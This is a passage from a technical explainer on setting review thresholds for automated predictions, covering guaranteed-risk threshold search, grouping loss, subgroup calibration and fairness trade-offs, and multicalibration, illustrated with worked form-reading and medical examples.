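Some researchers argue that a team can do without calibration. The team can take a labelled sample, count the errors above a candidate threshold and accept the threshold only if it can show from the sample that the error rate is low enough. It then uses the score only to rank cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed such a method, called selection with guaranteed risk, in 2017.

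The calculation is simplest when the sample contains no errors. Suppose a team fixes its threshold, randomly samples 299 unreviewed cases and finds that all of them are right. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, and it would be lower if the error rate were higher. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A sample of 298 cases would be too small, because the probability would be just over 5%.

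A single error raises the required sample to 473. A good system can fail by chance. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, a sample of 299 cases will contain no errors only 22% of the time. A team that wants a good chance of passing needs a larger sample and a rule that allows some errors.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, extend this to a search over thresholds. They use language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and they want the judgments to agree with the human majority at a chosen rate. The search has four steps:

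1. Start with a high threshold and count the cases above it in the labelled sample, along with the errors among them.
2. Calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible given those counts. For 95% confidence, this is the rate at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time.
3. If this upper bound is below the target, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

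Because the search stops at the first failure, the team can test many thresholds without weakening the guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence at every threshold to account for the number of tests. Jung and colleagues consider this too cautious when there are many thresholds. But their search has to start at a threshold with enough labelled cases above it. With a 1% target and 95% confidence, it fails immediately if there are fewer than 299 cases above the starting point.

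Jung and colleagues compared this search with two simpler approaches, using about 500 labelled cases and 1,000 random splits of the data. The first sets the threshold equal to the target agreement, as if the score were calibrated. The second uses the lowest threshold at which the labelled sample meets the target, without allowing for chance. Each cell shows the coverage, then the share of runs that met the target on new cases.

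| Method | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the score (GPT-4) | 89.6% / 42.0% | 95.2% / 0.1% |
| Use the observed error rate (GPT-4) | 57.7% / 47.5% | 60.9% / 54.4% |
| Test the upper bound (three models in sequence) | 55.7% / 90.8% | 63.2% / 91.0% |

Trusting the score missed the target almost every time on chatbot answers because GPT-4 was overconfident. Using the observed error rate succeeded only about half the time, as expected, because an observed rate just below the target is about as likely to understate the true rate as to overstate it. The full method met the target in about 91% of runs, in line with the 90% confidence level Jung and colleagues chose. It also used cheaper models for part of the work, so its coverage isn't directly comparable with that of the GPT-4 rows. The success rates are good evidence for testing a threshold before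 relying on it.

Conformal risk control, a related family of methods, usually gives a weaker guarantee than the method of Jung and colleagues. It keeps the error rate below the target on average over all the labelled samples a team might have drawn. But a team draws only one sample, and the error rate at the threshold set from that sample may exceed the target. Jung and colleagues' method limits the probability of that.

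For a policy with a known threshold, the most useful check in this section is to measure the error rate among unreviewed cases directly. If that rate is below 1 − *t*, the policy beats reviewing everything, however well or poorly the score is calibrated. A good score still matters for coverage. When Jung and colleagues used only Mistral-7B, a small model, and chose its threshold by the observed error rate, coverage was 5.6% on summaries and zero on chatbot answers.

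Like any promised error rate, the guarantee is an average over all unreviewed cases. The error rate can therefore be high for some kinds of cases, or for cases just above the threshold, if easier cases bring the average down.

In the three-set example, suppose an error is as bad as 20 reviews, so the team aims for an error rate below 5%. The cases scored 0.90 or higher have an error rate of 4.6%, so with enough labels the search would accept a threshold of 0.90. But the cases scored exactly 0.90 have an error rate of 6%, so leaving one unreviewed is, on average, as bad as 1.2 reviews. The accepted policy is better than reviewing everything, but it is worse than letting the model act alone only on the top set, by the equivalent of 200 reviews. To prevent this, the team can test the cases at or just above the candidate threshold as a separate group, which requires a labelled sample from that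 band.

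## Checking subgroups

A program reads figures from forms. An error costs as much as 10 reviews, so the review threshold is 0.90. In one month the program reads 1,000 typed forms and 1,000 handwritten ones, and gives every reading a score of 0.90. It is right on 97% of the typed forms and 83% of the handwritten ones. Over all 2,000 forms it is right 90% of the time, so the score is moderately calibrated and the unreviewed readings are as accurate as the threshold requires.

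| Policy | Reviews | Unreviewed errors | Total cost, in reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act alone on every form | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Review every form | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Act alone on typed forms only | 1,000 | 30 | 1,300 |
| Act alone on handwritten forms only | 1,000 | 170 | 2,700 |

The no-harm guarantee holds here, because acting alone on everything causes no more loss than reviewing everything. But the loss under both policies is the equivalent of 700 reviews higher than if the program acted alone on only the typed forms. Acting alone on everything also spreads the errors very unevenly, with 170 of the 200 affecting people who fill in their forms by hand. A check that pools all the forms can't detect either problem, although anyone can see whether a form is handwritten before deciding what to do with it.

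### When grouping loss is expensive

Forms with the same score have different chances of being right, which is called grouping loss. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. Each kind of form has a true probability 0.07 away from the average of 0.90, so the variance is 0.07², or 0.0049.

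They compare a policy with an ideal one that knows every case's true probability, and split the excess cost into two parts. The first comes from miscalibration, and recalibration removes all of it. This part arises only when a score and the share of outputs with that score that are correct fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The second comes from grouping loss, and recalibration removes none of it, because typed and handwritten forms that had the same score before recalibration still have the same score afterwards.

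The cost of grouping loss depends on where the true probabilities fall, so the variance alone doesn't determine it. It does set limits. Take the cases with one particular score, and let *V* be their grouping loss, *c* the share of them that is right, *t* the review threshold and *d* the distance between *c* and *t*. The excess cost per case is then at most

½ × cost of an error × (√(*V* + *d*²) − *d*).

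For the forms, *d* is 0, so the limit is ½ × 10 × 0.07 = 0.35 reviews per form, or 700 for all 2,000. The pooled policy wastes exactly this much, so a grouping loss of 0.0049 can't do worse at this error cost. When *c* equals *t*, the excess cost is also at least *V* times the cost of an error, which is 0.049 reviews per form here, so any grouping loss at the threshold adds some excess cost.

Further away it may cost nothing. The table keeps the same forms and the same scores and changes only the cost of an error.

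| Cost of an error, in reviews | Threshold | Cost of the policy that uses only the score | Cost of the best policy by type of form | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1,000 (act alone on all) | 1,000 (act alone on all) | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2,000 (act alone on all) | 1,300 (review handwritten) | 700 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2,000 (review all) | 1,600 (review handwritten) | 400 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 2,000 (review all) | 2,000 (review all) | 0 |

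At a threshold of 0.80 both kinds of form are accurate enough to skip review, and at 0.98 neither is. The difference between them matters only when the threshold falls between 0.83 and 0.97.

Recalibration removes most of the excess harm when the program's true accuracy is far from the threshold and its score is on the wrong side. Suppose every form scored 0.95, but the program was right on only 77% of the typed forms and 63% of the handwritten ones. The grouping loss would still be 0.0049. With a threshold of 0.90, acting on a form without review would be as bad, on average, as 3 reviews, while reviewing it would take only 1. Recalibration would lower every score to 0.70 and send all the forms to review, which removes the whole excess because both kinds of form belong there. When accuracy is close to the threshold, grouping loss causes most of the excess, and the team has to look for groups.

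Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They estimated the loss from miscalibration using a calibration curve. For grouping loss, they divided the inputs into regions and compared the regions at the same score. Then they applied nine methods of improving the scores and measured the gain from each.

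The estimated cost of miscalibration predicted the gain from recalibration by isotonic regression well, with an *r*² of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Expected calibration error predicted it very poorly, which makes sense because it ignores the threshold. Some of the other methods, such as retraining the model's last layer, could also reduce grouping loss. The estimated cost of grouping loss predicted their extra gain over recalibration with an *r*² of about 0.5, compared with 0.1 or less for calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC. The sum of the two estimates predicted the total gain from retraining the last layer with an *r*² of 0.83.

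None of the four other recalibration methods did better than isotonic regression, so a team that has already recalibrated has little to gain from a more sophisticated method. But the estimates of grouping loss detect only differences between the regions that the analyst has drawn, and the actual gains tended to be larger than predicted. A low estimate therefore doesn't prove that no group is badly served.

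### Review hours spent on the wrong group

Calibration errors in subgroups matter even to a team with fixed review hours, which needs only a good ranking. The team ranks items from different groups together by their scores, so an error in one group's scores also distorts the ranking.

Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 of the 2,000 forms. If every form scores 0.90, they have to choose at random, and they catch about 100 of the 200 errors. If they checked the handwritten forms, they would catch 170. Now suppose the typed forms score 0.89 and the handwritten ones 0.91. The average score is still exactly right, but the reviewers now check all the typed forms, because those score lower, and catch only 30 errors, far fewer than they would by choosing at random.

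Real scores also vary within each group. Even if they rank the forms perfectly within the typed group and within the handwritten group, the problem remains if one group's scores are too high relative to the other's. A single increasing correction for all forms can't fix it, but a separate correction for each group can, because it moves one group's scores relative to the other's.

### When a higher threshold fails a group

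Raising the threshold for everyone to reduce errors in a badly served group can help that group very little, or even lower its accuracy, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*.

Jones and colleagues trained neural networks on five datasets in which the right answer usually occurs with an irrelevant attribute. For example, patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) often have a chest drain as treatment. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no drain, who are still waiting for treatment. The researchers formed a group for each combination of right answer and attribute, and tracked the least accurate group as they raised the confidence threshold.

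| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Is the person blond? | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Water bird or land bird? | Background | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Pleural effusion? | Support device, such as a drain | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
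| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the three datasets with mixed results, the worst group gained at most 10 points before coverage became so low that the estimates were noisy, according to the researchers' summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog. The worst groups were often tiny. In CelebA, for example, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos showed blond men.

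Jones and colleagues explain the CelebA result with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. (Confidence here is on a log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of being right.) Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins near zero and keeps both tails. If the margins in a group follow a bell curve, accuracy rises with the threshold when the curve is centred above zero, because the tail of right answers is larger, and falls when the centre is below zero. For example, with a centre of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, 40% of all the answers are right, but only 32% of those with a confidence of at least 1 are. The worst group in CelebA started with an accuracy below 50%, so it fits this pattern.

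They also compared each policy with an imaginary one that leaves the same numbers of right and wrong answers unreviewed but picks them without regard to group. The worst group did substantially worse under the real policy, so selecting by confidence put it at a disadvantage relative to the other groups. The best remedy they found was to train models with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, but the method requires a group label for every training example.

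Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* by proving that subgroup calibration prevents the problem. If a score is calibrated within a group, raising the threshold can't lower the accuracy of that group's unreviewed cases, because their accuracy equals their average score, and removing the lowest scores raises the average. So if that accuracy falls as the threshold rises, and the fall is too large to be chance, the score is miscalibrated in that group.

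They then trained networks with a penalty that applies when knowing the group, in addition to the network's internal features, would help predict the right answer. They defined the groups only by the attribute, such as gender or the presence of a support device. The table shows the difference in precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) between two groups, averaged over all coverage levels.

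| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Penalty of Bu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income from census data) | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The penalty produced the smallest gap every time, while group DRO widened the gap on the X-rays. On the census data, the penalty lowered average accuracy from 0.931 to 0.887, but that dataset is somewhat artificial because Bu and colleagues had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to create a bias. On the other three datasets, average accuracy was higher with the penalty than with standard training.

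### Groups that depend on the right answer

The groups that Jones and colleagues used have a drawback for anyone who runs a review policy. Nobody can identify "patients with pleural effusion and no chest drain" at the time of the decision, because the decision is about whether the patient has pleural effusion. The proof by Bu and colleagues also doesn't cover such groups, and accuracy in them can fall as the threshold rises even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

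Suppose a model gives 900 patients a 5% risk of a disease and 100 patients a 60% risk, and both figures are exactly right. It labels the 900 "not ill" with a confidence of 0.95 and the 100 "ill" with a confidence of 0.60. Of the 105 patients who are ill, it labels 60 correctly, or 57%. If people review every case with a confidence below 0.90, only the 900 patients labelled "not ill" remain unreviewed. Accuracy rises from 91.5% across all patients to 95% among the unreviewed ones, but accuracy among ill patients drops from 57% to zero, because the 45 ill patients left unreviewed are all labelled "not ill".

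Those 45 patients may matter a great deal, but the way to protect them is to set the threshold by how bad it is to miss an illness. If missing one is as bad as doing 50 reviews, the threshold for "not ill" labels is 0.98, and all 900 go to review. A team sees the model's label before deciding whether to review a case, so it can set a separate threshold for each label.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found the same issue in intensive care. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, they tested models that estimate whether a patient has each of 25 conditions, from kidney failure to pneumonia. One model, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. Averaged over the conditions, its expected calibration error was only 2.08 percentage points, but it was 49.20 points for patients who had the condition and 8.86 for patients who did not. They conclude that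 the low overall figure hides severe miscalibration, especially for rare conditions.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers. The paper doesn't make the calculation below, but its figures allow it.

Among patients who have a condition, the outcome is always 1, so a patient with an estimated risk of 8% adds an error of 92 points, even if 8% was exactly right for patients like that one. Among patients who don't have it, the same estimate adds an error of 8 points. Now take all the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a risk *r*. A share *r* of them have the condition and each adds 1 − *r*. A share 1 − *r* don't have it and each adds *r*. Both products are *r*(1 − *r*), so for any calibrated score

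share with the condition × their average error = share without it × their average error.

Condition 20, "other upper respiratory disease", is the rarest of the 25 and affected 6.29% of the training patients. For the model that used only health records, the reported errors were 91.94 points for patients with the condition and 6.23 for those without. Multiplying each error by its group's share of patients gives 5.8 points for both groups. Assuming no estimated risk was above 50%, the average estimate was about 8.1% for patients with the condition and 6.2% for the others. The average across both groups, weighted by their size, is 6.3%, which matches how common the condition was.

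A calibrated model that can barely tell the patients apart would produce figures like these. The real model's AUROC for the condition was 0.623, and its ordinary calibration error was 0.98 points. A model that gave every patient a risk of 6.29% would be perfectly calibrated, yet its error would be 93.71 points for patients with the condition and 6.29 points for those without it. The real model's error of 92 points is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, though the match doesn't prove that the model is calibrated at every score.

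The outcome-based measure can improve while a model's calibration gets worse. When Lechuga López and colleagues weighted errors on rare conditions more heavily in training, MedFuse's error among patients with a condition went down, but its ordinary calibration error more than doubled, from 2.08 to 4.88 points. This is the same side effect of class weighting that raised the risks in the electrocardiogram model.

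The calculation above doesn't account for the paper's results on selective prediction. That test removed the predictions with the highest uncertainty, as a review policy would, and measured how well the model ranked the remaining patients. Ideally the ranking would improve, but MedFuse's AUROC fell from 0.739 on all patients to an average of 0.705 over the different coverage levels. Two other models that combine records and X-rays also got worse. The change varied widely by condition. For respiratory failure, the AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.872, but for acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke, it fell from 0.856 to 0.560. Temperature scaling made no difference.

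A drop in AUROC does not necessarily mean more errors. In the example with risks of 5% and 60%, sending the uncertain patients to review lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.50, because all the remaining patients have the same score, but the share of wrong labels among them also falls. For a review policy, the error rates among unreviewed "ill" labels and among unreviewed "not ill" labels are more useful than the AUROC.

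### Equal calibration and equal error rates

The formula that links the two errors also explains a well-known conflict in the study of fairness. Many people would want a given score to mean the same thing in every group. They would also want the average score for right outputs to be the same in every group, and the average score for wrong outputs to be the same in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score generally can't meet both conditions.

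Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right in a group, *x* the average score of the right outputs and *y* the average score of the wrong ones. If the score is calibrated in the group, then

*a* × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *a*) × *y*.

Now suppose that two groups have the same *x* and *y* but a different *a*. As *a* increases from one group to the other, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, unless both are zero. The two sides can therefore be equal in both groups only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that the score separates right from wrong perfectly. If the separation is imperfect, the conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate, which here is the model's accuracy.

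Chouldechova showed in 2017 that a similar conflict arises when a threshold turns scores into decisions. Suppose a new version of the form reader gives only two scores, 0.98 and 0.60, and is perfectly calibrated for both typed and handwritten forms. The threshold is still 0.90.

| | Typed forms | Handwritten forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored 0.98 (unreviewed) | 900 | 500 |
| Scored 0.60 (reviewed) | 100 | 500 |
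| Accuracy over all forms | 94.2% | 79.0% |
| Error rate among unreviewed forms | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong readings that go unreviewed | 18 of 58 (31%) | 10 of 210 (5%) |
| Right readings that go to review | 60 of 942 (6%) | 300 of 790 (38%) |

An auditor who checks the unreviewed forms will find the same error rate in both groups. One who checks the program's wrong readings will find that the policy misses 31% of them on typed forms but only 5% on handwritten ones. One who checks the program's correct readings will find that people who write by hand face far more unnecessary reviews. All three auditors are correct. Their findings differ because handwriting is harder for the program to read, not because of an error in the score.

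Forcing the rates to match would make the policy worse. To let 31% of the wrong handwritten readings through, the team would have to stop reviewing about 138 of the forms scored 0.60. Skipping each of those forms saves 1 review but causes expected harm equivalent to 4 reviews, so the change would produce a net loss equivalent to about 410 reviews. It would also harm the people whose forms were already the hardest to read.

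Pfohl, Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for medicine in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. If a model is calibrated in every subgroup and a given error is equally harmful in each, the same threshold is best for all of them. They tested this on models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. Training methods that pushed for equal performance across groups typically gave no group a higher net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold.

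Their argument assumes that capacity limits don't constrain the threshold and that the recorded outcomes are equally reliable in every group. A team should check both assumptions. If crowd-workers mislabel comments in one dialect more often than in another, for example, a score can be perfectly calibrated to their labels and still be wrong about which comments are toxic. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a shared threshold can look fairer than it is when the model misses differences between people within a group. The handwritten forms scored 0.60 could include neat ones that the program almost always reads correctly, and those would go to review unnecessarily.

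### Choosing which groups to check

A group is useful only if its cases can be identified before the decision. It can be defined by the type of form, the hospital, the language of a text or the model's own answer, but not by the true diagnosis. The attribute that defines the group need not be an input to the model, as long as someone records it. If it is missing for many cases, those cases should form their own group, because the policy has to handle them too.

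There should also be a reason to expect a difference. Good candidates include groups that were rare in the training data, groups with poorer inputs, such as blurred photographs, and groups where a shortcut the model may have learned stops working. In the X-ray example, patients without a chest drain are worth checking, and a hospital can identify them. Pfohl and colleagues compared patients by race, ethnicity, sex and existing illnesses such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Complaints and past errors are another source of ideas.

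Finally, the number of labelled cases each group needs depends on how far its accuracy is from the threshold. A random sample of 100 handwritten forms would contain about 17 errors, giving a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of roughly 11% to 26%. That is just enough to show that the error rate exceeds the 10% limit. If the program were right on 88% of the forms instead of 83%, the team would need about 1,000 labelled forms to show this. The labelled cases should be ones the system would handle alone, since reviewers catch errors in the others.

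Such numbers rule out very fine divisions, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues also warn against. It is usually better to check each attribute separately first, and then a few combinations that raise a specific concern.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a team tests 20 groups that are all fine, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. The risk is greater when an algorithm searches the data for the worst group, because it will pick out whichever group looks worst by chance. A group found this way needs a second test on new cases before anyone changes the policy.

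For each group, the team should compare the accuracy of unreviewed cases with the accuracy the policy requires. Comparing the groups only with each other can mislead. With a threshold of 0.80, the typed and handwritten forms should both skip review, even though their accuracy differs by 14 points. Two groups at 91% and 89% differ by only 2 points, but if the threshold is 0.90, the group at 89% should be reviewed.

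## Repairing subgroup errors with multicalibration

If every case belongs to exactly one group, a team can repair the score by recalibrating each group separately, but real groups usually overlap. Suppose half of the typed forms and half of the handwritten forms in the earlier example arrive as scans and the rest as photographs, 500 of each. The program still scores every reading 0.90.

| Share right | Scanned | Photographed | Both |
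| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Handwritten | 94% | 72% | 83% |
| Both | 96% | 84% | 90% |

A team that looks only at the totals might subtract 0.07 for handwriting and 0.06 for photographs. Handwritten photographs would then score 0.77 and handwritten scans 0.83. The average score for handwritten forms would be 0.80, although 83% of them are right, because the correction for photographs also lowers the handwriting average.

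Recalibrating all four combinations separately would work here, but 20 yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, and most of those would contain few cases or none. Multicalibration requires the score to be approximately calibrated only in the chosen groups, such as "handwritten" and "photographed", not in every combination of them.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration and a weaker condition that later papers call *multiaccuracy*. Both use a collection of groups and a tolerance *α*, such as 0.03.

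- **Multiaccuracy:** in every group, the average score is within *α* of the share that is right.
- **Multicalibration:** in every group, and for every score *v*, the share right among the group's cases with that score is within *α* of *v*. Exceptions may cover at most a share *α* of the group, because some scores are too rare to check.

In the terms used so far, multiaccuracy is calibration-in-the-large within each group, and multicalibration is moderate calibration within each group.

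Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a simple way to get multiaccuracy. A regression adds one correction per group and chooses all the corrections together, so that they minimise the squared error. With the groups "all forms", "handwritten" and "photographed", it gives these scores:

| | Scanned | Photographed |
| --- | --- | --- |
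| Typed | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The average scores are now correct for handwritten forms (0.83) and for photographs (0.84). But handwritten scans score 0.89, so they would go to review at a threshold of 0.90 even though 94% of them are right. The regression also produces a score of 1.03, which is impossible for a probability. A logistic version avoids this.

Definitions of multicalibration differ in how they treat small groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same tolerance to every group above a minimum size. Detommaso and colleagues require the average squared gap in a group to be below *α* divided by the group's share of all cases. With *α* = 0.0001, the typical gap must be below 1.4 points in a group with half of the cases, but it can approach 10 points in a group with 1% of them. Buyers of a "multicalibrated" score therefore need to know which definition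 the seller used.

### The algorithm

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works on *cells*, each containing the cases from one group with the same or nearly the same score.

1. Start with the existing score, or with 0.5 for every case.
2. In every cell with enough cases, compare the average score with the share that is right.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift all the scores in the cell by the gap.
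4. Repeat until no cell has too large a gap.

The program is right on 83% of the handwritten forms with a score of 0.90, so the gap for that cell is −0.07 and their score becomes 0.83. With a review threshold of 0.90, this one shift sends all the handwritten forms to review and lowers the policy's total loss, measured in reviews, from 2,000 to 1,300.

Each shift moves cases into other cells, so the comparison has to start again. The table shows the whole repair for the forms, with a tolerance of 3 points. The repair starts with the cell where a shift lowers the squared error most, as Detommaso and colleagues do, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct the cells in any order.

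| Round | Cell | Forms | Old score | New score | Fall in squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Handwritten, scored 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Photographed, scored 0.83 | 500 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.0030 |
| 3 | All forms scored 0.83 | 500 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | All forms scored 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.0025 |

After the second round, only handwritten scans still score 0.83. The third round raises them to 0.94, which is high enough to skip review. The 500 handwritten photographs go to people, and the other 1,500 forms contain 60 errors, so the total loss is equivalent to 1,100 reviews. Typed photographs and typed scans keep a common score of 0.97 because their true values, 96% and 98%, are both within the tolerance.

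### Why the algorithm stops

Because each shift can create new gaps elsewhere, the algorithm might seem likely to go in circles. The squared error rules this out. In a cell with score *v* where a share *u* is right, the average squared error is

(*v* − *u*)² + *u*(1 − *u*).

Changing the score to *u* removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The mean squared error over all cases therefore falls by the squared gap times the share of cases in the cell. For the first shift, that is 0.07² × 0.5, or about 0.0025. If a cell pools several similar scores, the error falls by at least as much.

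The squared error can't go below zero, so the number of shifts is limited. Suppose the algorithm corrects only gaps above 3 points in cells that hold at least 1% of all cases. Each shift then lowers the squared error by at least 0.03² × 0.01, or 0.000009. The forms start with a squared error of 0.09, so there can be at most 10,000 shifts, though there were four in the example.

The same argument shows that the repair improves accuracy, measured by squared error, whereas many other fairness corrections reduce it. Rounding the scores to a grid can raise the squared error slightly, so the guarantee in Detommaso and colleagues' version allows for a small increase. A more serious limitation is that the argument assumes the team knows the true share of correct answers in each cell, when it has only an estimate from labelled cases.

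### Searching for groups that nobody listed

The basic algorithm checks every listed group, so it is slow when the list is long and misses any group nobody thought of. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how a learning algorithm can search for miscalibrated groups instead. The learning algorithm uses each case's *residual*, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the score. At a score of 0.90, a right reading has a residual of +0.10 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.90.

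If the score is calibrated in every group, the residuals average zero in every group, and nothing known about a case helps to predict them. If handwritten forms have an average score of 0.90 but only 83% are right, their residuals average −0.07. A multicalibration algorithm looks for such patterns by training a second model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the residuals from the recorded facts about each case. Where the predicted residual is negative, the scores are too high. The algorithm shifts the scores in the predicted direction, recalculates the residuals and trains again, until the second model finds no pattern.

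The model only has to produce something correlated with the residuals, not identify the faulty group exactly, because a small enough shift in that direction lowers the squared error. A *weak agnostic learner* is a method that reliably finds such a correlation whenever some group in a given class has one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration over a class of groups is about as hard as this learning problem, which many researchers believe is very hard for rich classes. A search may therefore find nothing even when a group is faulty. It also can't find a group if nobody recorded the attribute that defines it.

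In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a tool that the technology company Meta uses. MCGrad trains gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of those before them. The user names features, such as age and country, instead of groups. The current score is also an input, so a tree can separate out "handwritten forms scored above 0.85". The training repeats in rounds, with each round's corrected score becoming an input to the next. Stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on 6 of 11 public datasets.

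### How much calibration does abstention need?

Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve than multicalibration. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) proves that a score that is multiaccurate and calibrated overall is enough for one kind of abstention policy.

Their policy answers a yes-or-no question or abstains, and it should almost never be wrong. They compare it with a chosen set of benchmark rules, such as small decision trees, that never make a mistake when they answer. Given an allowance *ε*, the policy must meet two requirements:

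- Its wrong answers make up at most a share *ε* of all cases.
- In every chosen group, it abstains hardly more often than the best benchmark rule for that group. The excess is at most *ε*, again as a share of all cases.

The score here is the probability that the answer is "yes". The policy outputs "yes" when the score is 1 − *ε* or above, "no" when it is *ε* or below, and abstains in between. The following proof uses *ε* = 0.05.

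1. Take the part of a group where the best rule says "yes". The rule never errs, so the right answer is "yes" for every case there.
2. The score has to be multiaccurate on every combination of a benchmark rule and a group, to within *ε*²/8, or about 0.0003 of all cases. The scores in this part must therefore be close to 1 on average. Each case scored below 0.95 falls short by more than 0.05, so such cases can make up at most 0.0003/0.05, or about 0.6%, of all cases. The policy answers nearly everywhere else that the rule does.
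3. The same reasoning works for "no".
4. Because the score is calibrated overall, answers given at 0.95 or above are right about 95% of the time or more.

The theorem covers only the groups and rules chosen in advance, and its guarantee can be weak. If outcomes are noisy, a rule that never errs may have to abstain on every case, and then any policy matches it. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. With *ε* = 0.01, all the permitted errors could fall in a group with 5% of the cases, which would give that group an error rate of 20%.

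Most review policies instead accept some errors and weigh them against a fixed penalty per review. For these policies, Casacuberta and Kanade prove that a single score can serve many penalties, each with its own range of scores in which to abstain. In a test on 10,000 synthetic cases, one such score had a total loss of 0.088 when the penalty for abstaining was 0.1 and 0.139 when it was 0.2. Decision trees trained separately for each penalty had losses of 0.098 and 0.194. But the proof uses full multicalibration, and Casacuberta and Kanade leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

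An invented example shows why multiaccuracy over the groups alone isn't enough at a fixed cost. Two groups each have 500 cases at each of two scores.

| Share right | Scored 0.80 | Scored 0.93 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 86% | 87% | 86.5% |
| Group B | 74% | 99% | 86.5% |
| Both groups | 80% | 93% | 86.5% |

The score is perfectly calibrated over all cases, and its average of 0.865 matches the accuracy in each group. If one error is as bad as 10 reviews, the system acts alone on every case scored 0.93. In group A, this saves 500 reviews but leaves 65 errors, which are as bad as 650 reviews, so the group would be better off if people reviewed everything.

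A team with one known threshold can use a requirement between the two conditions, that the policy does no worse in any group than either reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. Checking this takes only two cells per group, one on each side of the threshold. Full multicalibration is worth the extra effort mainly when users weigh mistakes against review time differently or the threshold is likely to change.

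### The cost in labels

The difference in price is large. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a team needs about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

labelled cases. For an accuracy near 0.90 and a margin of 3 points, that is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 384 cases in each cell.

With 20 separate groups and 10 score levels, there are 200 cells, which need about 77,000 labels. A team that checks only the region above its threshold has 20 cells, one per group, and needs about 7,700 labels. If each label takes two minutes, that is roughly 260 hours instead of 2,600. Checking the region below the threshold as well may require no extra labeling, since reviewers already label those cases.

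The cheaper check measures only an average for each group, so it can still miss a problem just above the threshold.

Lower score levels raise these totals because they need more labels, up to about 1,070 per cell where accuracy is near 50%. If groups overlap, fewer labels are needed because one labelled form can count towards both "handwritten" and "photographed". If a group contains 1% of the unreviewed cases, a random sample needs about 38,400 cases to include 384 from that group, so it is better to sample from each group directly.

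Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 20 groups to 400 roughly doubles it. The bound grows much faster with precision. It grows with 1/*α* to the power 5.5, where *α* is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest adding groups before tightening the tolerance.

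### Small groups and overfitting

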